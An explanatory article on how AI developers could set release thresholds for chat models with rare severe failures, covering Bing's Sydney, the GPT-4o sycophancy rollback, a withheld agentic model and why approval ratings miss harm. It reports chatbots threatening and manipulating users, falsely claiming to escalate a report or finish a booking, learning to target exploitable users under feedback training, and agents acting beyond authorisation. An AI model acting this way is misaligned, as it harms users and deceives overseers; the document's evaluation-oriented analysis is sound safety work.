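# Release thresholds for conversational AI models with rare severe failures

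## What happened when well-liked chatbots were released?

A release threshold is the standard of evidence that a developer sets for a new AI model before releasing it to the public. Setting one is hard for conversational models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because a single model takes part in millions of different conversations, and a small fraction can go badly wrong even when most are useful and pleasant. A session is one continuous conversation between a user and a model. A severe failure is a session in which the model threatens or manipulates the user, or does comparably serious harm. The failure rate is the share of sessions (or, where stated, of messages or users) with such a failure.

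Most of the background comes from two launches, Microsoft's Bing chat in February 2023 and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025. Early users rated both products well, but the companies had to change them quickly.

### How developers train, test and release a chat model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next words in a large amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages in unusual detail. The company fine-tunes this base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and it then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Separate signals may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether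 users like it. The relative weight of the signals shapes how the finished model behaves, so adding one can weaken the influence of the others.

The candidate model then goes through review. In 2025, OpenAI's process began with offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and other areas, run without live users. Experienced staff also spent long periods talking with each candidate, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Then came safety evaluations and, for the most capable models, red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it will occur in ordinary use, so Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the company's safety work for its search engine, treats red teaming and the measurement of harm as separate tasks. For big launches,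 OpenAI describes its safety testing in a public document called a system card.

The final check is often an A/B test. The developer gives the new version to a small number of users, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI's comparison used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and usage patterns. All of these are aggregates. The simplest is the approval rate, the share of rated responses or sessions that users mark as good.

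### Bing chat, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat feature to its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI. It admitted users gradually from a waitlist to find problems before a wider release. By its own account, Microsoft began examining the unreleased GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, and worked with OpenAI to provoke harmful responses from a version with no added safeguards. Several rounds of red teaming on the Bing product itself followed before the preview opened, and a separate group of testers, who were not trying to provoke harmful responses, looked for ordinary shortcomings.

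About a week into the preview, Microsoft published its first results in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. People in more than 169 countries were trying the product, and feedback was "mostly positive", with 71% giving the "AI-powered answers" a thumbs-up. This figure concerned the answers that Bing generated and did not measure how whole conversations had gone. Microsoft discussed the chat feature separately, citing "healthy engagement" but no approval rate. The wording ("71% of you") also leaves it unclear whether the percentage refers to users or to individual ratings, and Microsoft did not state how many people had rated anything.

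Further down the same post, Microsoft acknowledged that in chat sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its "designed tone". The company said that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that it took a lot of prompting to get such responses, "so most of you won't run into it".

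Some users encountered behavior more serious than the word "tone" suggests. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, an article for Fortune, Mollman (2023) recounted the best-known session, that of the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Bing's chatbot told Roose, among other things, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was "not happily married". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* described this as an attempt to convince Roose to leave his marriage, which is manipulation in any ordinary sense, whether or not it was likely to succeed.

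Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, more than two months before the Bing launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted an exchange with Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. According to the post, the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot, and when Gupta mentioned reporting it, its reply included "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the post in 2023, remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered it seemed to have no idea what was going on. Fortune could not confirm the exchange was authentic, and Microsoft declined to comment on it. Mollman noted, however, that the replies resembled those that Roose and others received later.

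Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but if Gupta's post is genuine, the behaviour had already appeared in a test market, and the evidence was left in a customer support queue and did not affect the launch. Although Microsoft could not have judged from a single post how common the behaviour was, it could have learned what to look for.

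OpenAI, the model's developer, also reportedly warned Microsoft against rushing it into Bing without further training. This claim rests on a Wall Street Journal story, which Engadget and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* both relayed. Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's published account of the launch mentions the warning.

Microsoft addressed the problem by shortening conversations. Later in February, it announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, counting a user's question and Bing's reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

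Microsoft justified the cap by saying that the "vast majority" of users found what they wanted within 5 turns and that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. Neither post gives the share of sessions with 15 or more questions, the length at which Microsoft had reported problems. It must have been at least that 1%, because a conversation of 50 messages contains about 25 questions even if the count includes Bing's replies. Out of a million conversations, 1% is 10,000 long ones. Most of those were presumably harmless, but the figure explains how Microsoft could be right that most users would never see the problem while newspapers kept finding people who had.

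The cap confined the product to short conversations, where Microsoft had seen less trouble, but did not make the model safer in long ones. Few users lost anything they had been using, but some complained, and the company soon relaxed the cap. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported an increase to 6 turns per session and 60 per day a week later, and within months the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Hardly anyone seems to have needed the extra turns. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft wrote "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously" in a September 2023 post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced.

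### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (the feature that carries information about a user between conversations). Staff had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial.

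One of the changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not describe an experiment that separates the effects of each change, so its explanation is plausible but not proven.

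The update then went through review, where offline evaluations "generally looked good" and the small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the staff who tested it by hand explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but several said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation in its release process that could have quantified this impression. It was researching related matters, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of the process. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, and largely did not cover bad behaviour towards ordinary users.

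OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable figures against an unease that nobody could quantify. It relied on the figures, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback most closely over the next two days, after the rollout had finished. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have destabilised the service. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback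 and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI described behaviour more serious than flattery. It said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and it connected this behaviour with risks to mental health. OpenAI published no failure rate, so the number of sessions that went that far is unknown.

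OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases offer new models first to users who volunteer for an early trial. Most importantly, it said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. That policy would have been enough to stop the April update, but OpenAI set no numerical threshold for how much bad behaviour is too much.

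### Threats and flattery

In both cases, the company had tested its product before release and real users had reacted favourably. Someone had also noticed the problem early, but the evidence was a forum post in one case and a feeling among testers in the other, which carried little weight next to a percentage. Each company corrected the problem only after the public had encountered it.

These failures differ in how users perceived the harm. A person who reads "You are irrelevant and doomed" knows that something is wrong, and may well complain or publish a screenshot. If that person also presses thumbs-down, the vote is correct but hard to notice among the many positive ones. Flattery is harder to catch because the user may welcome it and press thumbs-up. That vote counts in the model's favour during the A/B test, and if ratings also feed the reward, as they did in April 2025, training makes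 flattery more likely.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) documents an extreme case of validation that the user welcomed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. The episode dated from May 2025, after the rollback. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation inside OpenAI. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. One case cannot establish a rate, and this one does not show that the April update was to blame. But usage counts would make a user who wrote this much, every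 day for a month, look very satisfied.

### A model held back, and the decision behind it

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite choice, confirming that it had scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex without human help. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, cited Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cited the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the model would press ahead with a task without asking permission and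 sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

These are failures of an agent carrying out tasks, and they differ from threats or flattery in conversation. As in April 2025, the model was better on some measures and worse in its conduct, but this time the decision was based on conduct. The case supports only limited conclusions, because OpenAI had reasons for caution beyond its test results. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents entered government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due at the White House the next day. Jain's statement also included no figure for the threshold or for how far the model fell short of it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the same rule would stop the next model.

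A lab in this position has a candidate model that most users like, and has perhaps seen two severe failures, or none, in a limited number of test sessions. It can release the model to everyone, release it under restrictions such as Microsoft's cap, or hold it back. If it ships a model whose failure rate is too high, users are harmed. With 500 million weekly users, a weekly rate of one severe failure per million users would affect 500 people a week. If it holds back a model that was safe enough, users go without the improvements and the lab loses time and money. No finite number of test sessions can rule out both mistakes. The lab therefore has to decide, before it sees the results, what failure rate it would refuse to ship, how small a chance it will accept of shipping such a model by mistake, and how many sessions it must examine to keep the chance that small.

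## Why do satisfaction scores miss rare severe failures?

A lab deciding whether to release a model usually has more approval ratings than any other evidence about how people experience the model. These ratings can miss severe failures for three reasons. If a failure is rare, its victims' bad ratings barely change the average. Few users rate anything, and harmed users may be less likely to do so than satisfied ones. Some harmed users also give good ratings because they do not recognise the harm or because they wanted what the model gave them. A larger sample can make a small change in the average easier to detect, but it cannot replace the ratings that harmed users never gave or correct the ratings of those who approved.

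### How an average dilutes rare failures

Suppose users approve of 90% of their sessions with a lab's current model. The lab tests a new version that is identical except that it threatens the user in 1 session per 1,000, and every threatened user presses thumbs-down. Nine in ten of those users would otherwise have approved, so the approval rate falls by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 percentage points, from 90% to 89.91%.

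An A/B test needs a very large sample to detect such a drop. By a common convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of rated sessions needed in each arm (each of the two groups of users) is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.8991, n is about 1.75 million. By the time the lab had collected that many ratings, the new version would have threatened about 1,750 of the people who gave them.

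The required sample grows with the inverse square of the failure rate. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions requires about 174 million rated sessions per arm. The formula underestimates the sample needed because it treats every rating as independent, whereas in practice one person often rates several sessions.

Even if a lab detected the drop, it could not tell from the approval rate what caused it, because slower responses or a few more refusals could also lower approval by 0.09 points. And if the new version were slightly better at ordinary tasks, so that approval rose by 0.1 points elsewhere, the overall rate would rise despite the threats. A thumbs-down doesn't record severity, so a threat counts the same as a dull recipe. If the lab instead checked 10,000 sessions with the new version for threats, it could expect to find about ten.

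### Who rates and who does not

Users rate only a small fraction of what they read. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages.

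If users rate 2% of sessions, each arm needs about 87 million sessions to produce 1.75 million rated ones. The new version would threaten about 87,000 people before the test ended.

Some users don't submit feedback for ordinary reasons. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Those who had never submitted feedback most often said that they did not know about the option (27 people, 34.6%) or that they lacked the time or interest (21 people, 26.9%). If these were the only reasons, the ratings would be sparse but still roughly representative.

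The more serious problem arises when the decision to rate depends on how the session went. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial deployment in which the raw ratings suggested that 34% of interactions were good, while a corrected estimate put the share at 83%, because dissatisfied users had been far more likely to respond. The paper also simulates selective feedback on a public dataset with a stand-in for true quality. The raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's correction, which groups interactions by topic and weights each topic by its real share of traffic, reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when it was also given rough information about how often users press each button. Even an error of 4 points is more than forty times the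 0.09-point drop in the example above.

An A/B test avoids part of this problem because the same rating habits affect both arms and largely cancel out. They don't cancel for severe failures that occur in only one arm, so the result then depends on how often harmed users rate compared with everyone else. The table continues the same example, with a failure in 1 session per 1,000 and a thumbs-down from every harmed user who rates.

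| How often harmed users rate, compared with others | Drop in the approval rate | Rated sessions needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as often | 0.89 points | about 18,000 |
| Equally often | 0.09 points | about 1.75 million |
| Half as often | 0.045 points | about 7 million |
| Never | none | no number is enough |

We don't know which row describes a person whom a chatbot has threatened. The Cisco example suggests that angry users rate more, which would make severe failures more visible in the scores. But some unhappy users simply leave. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of developers' prompts, and found that developers who wrote more negatively in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and a developer annoyed by faulty code is not much like someone who has been threatened. Still,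 a user who leaves after one terrible session gives at most a few bad ratings, while a satisfied user may keep giving good ones for months.

### When users approve of the harm

Both problems so far involve harmed users who are unhappy. The best evidence that harmed users are not always unhappy comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service.

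The study concerns what its authors call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such an outcome. They distinguished three types:

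- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. At the severe level, the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the model. At the severe level, the user does so systematically.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner. At the severe level, this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

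One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because the model could rate a conversation moderate when the human rated it severe and still be within one level.

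Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe value judgment distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion potential. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. Vulnerability is not a model failure, but the three types of distortion potential combined were more common among more vulnerable users.

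A separate set of 563,612 interactions, which users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, shows how users felt about such conversations. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for all three types. The paper gives these three rates only in a chart, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its exact size. The pattern held across subject areas, so it is unlikely to arise simply because people who discuss relationships rate more generously than people who write code.

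The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message the model had drafted. Approval was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, but above average where they had apparently come to believe something false. Users recognised the first kind of harm but not the second, just as they had recognised the harm in Bing's threats but not in GPT-4o's flattery.

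When users approve of harmful sessions, collecting more data strengthens the wrong conclusion. If a new model validated delusions in 1 session per 1,000, and users approved of 95% of those sessions instead of the usual 90%, its overall approval rate would rise by 0.005 percentage points. A large enough A/B test would correctly show that users preferred the new model despite these failures.

The study measures potential for harm, and most of the flagged conversations may have done no lasting harm. The comparison of ratings also pools moderate and severe cases. In the December sample, moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe, so the high approval may mostly reflect the milder cases. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that ratings may be high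 because people have a robust desire to defer to someone else. If so, a thumbs-up correctly indicates that the user wanted to be told what to do, but not whether this was bad for the user.

Approval is also a poor alarm over time. In the same data, the monthly approval rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while moderate or severe potential became more common among the rated interactions. The researchers could not identify the cause of that increase, which may reflect changes in who uses Claude or who gives feedback. But anyone watching only the approval rate would have thought the product was improving. The rate also fell by 2.3 points between August and September 2025 and recovered the next month. That temporary fall was about 25 times larger than the drop that one threat per 1,000 sessions would cause.

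### What happens when developers train on approval

User approval becomes more dangerous when a developer uses it to train the model as well as to judge it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this risk in simulation before OpenAI's GPT-4o update made it widely known.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, which scored its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process. They did this for therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

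When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to keep gambling, stealing or taking drugs.

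The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. In a follow-up where half of the users were exploitable, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as exploitable.

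If a model manipulated 2% of users and this raised their approval from 90% to 95%, while everyone else's approval stayed the same, overall approval would rise by 0.1 percentage points. In an A/B test, this would look like a small improvement.

Two remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original, and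 the added safety data improved some harmful models' scores without making them safer.

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always failed. They tested the 2% case only in the therapy setting, where the profiles gave the model an unusually clear signal. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

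Later work with real users supports part of the result. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which responses would receive a Love reaction, and used its predictions to train a chatbot, alongside reward signals for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a small weight on the new signal and by 28% with a larger one, while measured helpfulness and safety declined somewhat in both versions. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When the signal was weighted too heavily, the chatbot learned to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The predictor also tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them. Training on real reactions therefore taught the chatbot to elicit approval for its own sake, but the behaviour was far milder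 than in the simulations, and the experiment was not designed to test whether the chatbot singled out susceptible users.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from groups of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering answers, picking from larger groups should have made them more common, but their share did not change substantially. This preference model was therefore a less harmful training signal than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not remove the behaviour.

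The test's definition of disempowerment was also broad. In one example, a parent asks what to do during a toddler's tantrum. Both responses advise the parent to keep the television off, but the one that "supports disempowerment" has a more commanding tone. Many parents would reasonably prefer the more commanding response. The researchers add that the model that labeled the responses was inconsistent, so the results provide little evidence about threats or deliberate manipulation.

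### What approval ratings are good for

Approval is a useful measure of common experiences. If a new version is slower, ruder or worse at everyday tasks for many people, ratings will show it fairly quickly. Ratings can also help before release. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their predictor's scores for ten versions of the chatbot and the change in Love reactions that each version produced in live tests. They proposed using the score to block releases that users would like less, but only alongside separate checks on safety, accuracy and helpfulness, because the score mainly captures a positive tone.

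Reviewers can also use individual ratings to choose which conversations to read. A single thumbs-down can lead them to a threatening message if someone opens the session. Users' messages offer more leads than their ratings. The automated method of Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a rating. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 75% of cases, which is good enough for choosing what to read but not for estimating the rate of a rare failure. It would also miss the failure when a user is happy to have a delusion confirmed.

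A clear fall in approval is a good reason to stop a release and investigate, but a stable or rising score provides almost no evidence about whether the model threatens or manipulates 1 user in 10,000.

Developers can instead measure the harmful behaviour itself. In a later analysis of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic responses in 9% of conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The company then created training examples from the situations where the problem was most common, and the rate in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to the next model, Opus 4.7. Neither the starting rate nor the improvement could have been measured with an approval score. Counting severe failures in the same way requires a definition precise enough for different graders to agree on which sessions contain one.

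## What should count as a severe failure, and how should it be counted?

To state a failure rate, a lab needs a definition of severe failure, a unit to count in, and a grader (a person or model that labels whether a session contains a severe failure). The choice of unit alone can change the rate two-hundredfold, and a grader that seems accurate can inflate it tenfold. A lab should choose all three before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the ones that let the model pass.

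A grader usually sees only the transcript, so a usable definition has to rest on what the model wrote.

### Threats

Most of the recent philosophical work on threats starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version in which P coerces Q if P wants to keep Q from doing something, P tells Q that P will make doing it less desirable, Q believes this, and Q refrains partly for that reason.

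The last condition doesn't suit a release test, because a lab should count attempts at coercion even when they fail. A user who laughs off a threat and carries on hasn't been coerced, but the model still made the threat. Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion has to succeed, and some separate coercion from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt.

Nozick's analysis covers only threats with a condition attached ("do this, or else"). Sydney's reported reply to Deepa Gupta ("You are alone and powerless") contains no condition and no stated plan to do anything, yet it is plainly an attempt to intimidate. A working definition could therefore read:

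*A threat is a message in which the model states or implies that it will harm the user or someone close to them, or get others to do so, or in which it tries to intimidate the user by claiming power over them. It needs no condition, and the user need not believe it or give in.*

"Harm" means making someone worse off, so what counts as harm depends on the comparison. Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the standard work, uses the second comparison, which also gives sensible answers for chatbots. A companion chatbot that insulted a user every day and promised to stop if the user subscribed would be making a threat, even though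 the user would be no worse off than before. A chatbot that said it would end the conversation if the user kept insulting it would not be, because users aren't entitled to have it listen to insults.

### Manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories into three families, and each misses familiar cases. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason by staying hidden, guilt trips and nagging don't count, since the target usually notices them. Defining it as trickery leaves out peer pressure, and defining it as pressure short of coercion leaves out deception. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined two of these approaches, proposing that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers far more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common, and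 some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition exists.

A lab can use an approximate definition of manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a right against manipulation, argues that such a definition is enough if it picks out the forms that regulators should target. Similarly, a grading guide only needs to pick out the forms that the lab should count as severe failures.

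*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites a definition of intent that doesn't require a humanlike mind. A system acts with intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of working out how that behaviour would affect a goal. This definition separates systematic manipulation from accidents, which helps a lab find the cause of a problem. But a grader can rarely establish intent from a transcript, and intent matters little for release because a user is no better off if the model pressures them by accident.

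The definition also should not require that the manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes process harm, which any attempt to get around a person's reasoning causes, from outcome harm, which occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. In the paper's experiments at Google DeepMind, 10,101 people made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements, some after talking with a model that had a hidden goal. In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A count of manipulative sessions therefore measures the model's conduct, which is what a lab can observe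 most reliably before release, and not the number of people the model has injured.

The same study supplies a practical list of eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

With such a list, the definition could read:

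*Manipulation is an attempt to move the user towards a belief, feeling or decision by deceiving them or by exploiting a weakness such as fear, guilt, loneliness or self-doubt. The grader must quote the message, name the tactic, and name the belief, feeling or decision. It is a severe failure if it concerns health, safety, significant money, a close relationship or the user's grip on reality, or if the model keeps it up for much of the session.*

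### Four hard cases

If a user asks for a thriller in which the model plays a kidnapper who threatens the hero, the threat is not a failure, because its target is fictional and the user requested it. It becomes one if the model continues after the user asks it to stop, or brings in the user's real life unasked. The grader has to read the session from the start, since the request may have come forty messages earlier. Role-play can also affect a user's real life, and agreeing to it doesn't make real financial pressure acceptable. Sharma and colleagues found users who called the model "Master" and asked it to command or punish them, in exchanges that extended to their finances and physical safety.

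A blunt warning, such as "If you stop this medicine suddenly, you could have a seizure", is not a threat, even though it may frighten the user more than many threats would, because the model is predicting the seizure, not proposing to cause it. If the warning is true, it isn't manipulation either, even though it works through fear, but inventing or grossly exaggerating a danger would be. The grader may therefore need to check medical facts as well as tone.

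Persuasion with true reasons is acceptable even when it is forceful. Akbulut and colleagues call it rational persuasion, because it gives people evidence that they can examine and reject. It is harder to judge how a model selects and frames true facts. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them. Every answer selects and frames its facts, so nearly every session would count as deceptive under a strict rule. A workable rule counts an omission as deception only if the model presents its advice as balanced but leaves out a fact that would probably have changed the decision, such as the chance of losing half the money.

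Flattery that feeds a delusion fits the usual theories of manipulation worst. Suppose a user says that the government is tracking them, and the model replies "CONFIRMED". The model has no obvious goal, hides nothing and applies no pressure, and the user wanted this answer. Michael Klenk's theory, on which a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons, comes closest to covering this case. In the data of Sharma and colleagues, this kind of validation was the most common way the model could distort a user's view of reality, ahead of invented facts. Whether a lab counts such replies shouldn't depend on whether they meet a definition of manipulation. It can list "confirms a delusion" as a separate severe failure, under comparably serious harm, and exclude trivial cases such as playing along with a horoscope.

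### How far graders agree

Experts will disagree about how to grade responses even when they share a guide. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to people in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two raters who each labeled half the responses undesirable at random would agree in about 50% of cases.

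Akbulut and colleagues found much less agreement on a small set of borderline messages. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was −0.046 between experts and laypeople and 0.15 between experts and a model grader. Both this set and OpenAI's were difficult, so agreement on ordinary sessions should be higher.

Agreement across all sessions is less informative when failures are rare. Two graders who never flag anything would agree on every session, even if 1 in 1,000 contained a failure. Labs should therefore report agreement on the sessions that at least one grader flagged. Before the test, two graders can label the same pilot sessions separately, review their disagreements, revise the grading guide and try again on new sessions. The guide should stay fixed once the test begins.

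### Severity classes

Factory inspectors commonly sort defects into three classes by severity, since a scratch on a kettle's lid matters less than a casing that gives electric shocks. These classes carry over fairly naturally to chat models.

| Class | In a factory | In a chat session |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | could injure someone | a threat, manipulation over a serious decision, confirming a delusion |
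| Major | makes the product fail or much less useful | a guilt trip to keep the user chatting, a false claim to have finished a task |
| Minor | departs from the specification but hardly affects use | empty flattery, an irritable tone |

Severe failures correspond to the critical class. The inspector sets a separate limit for each class, with the strictest for critical defects.

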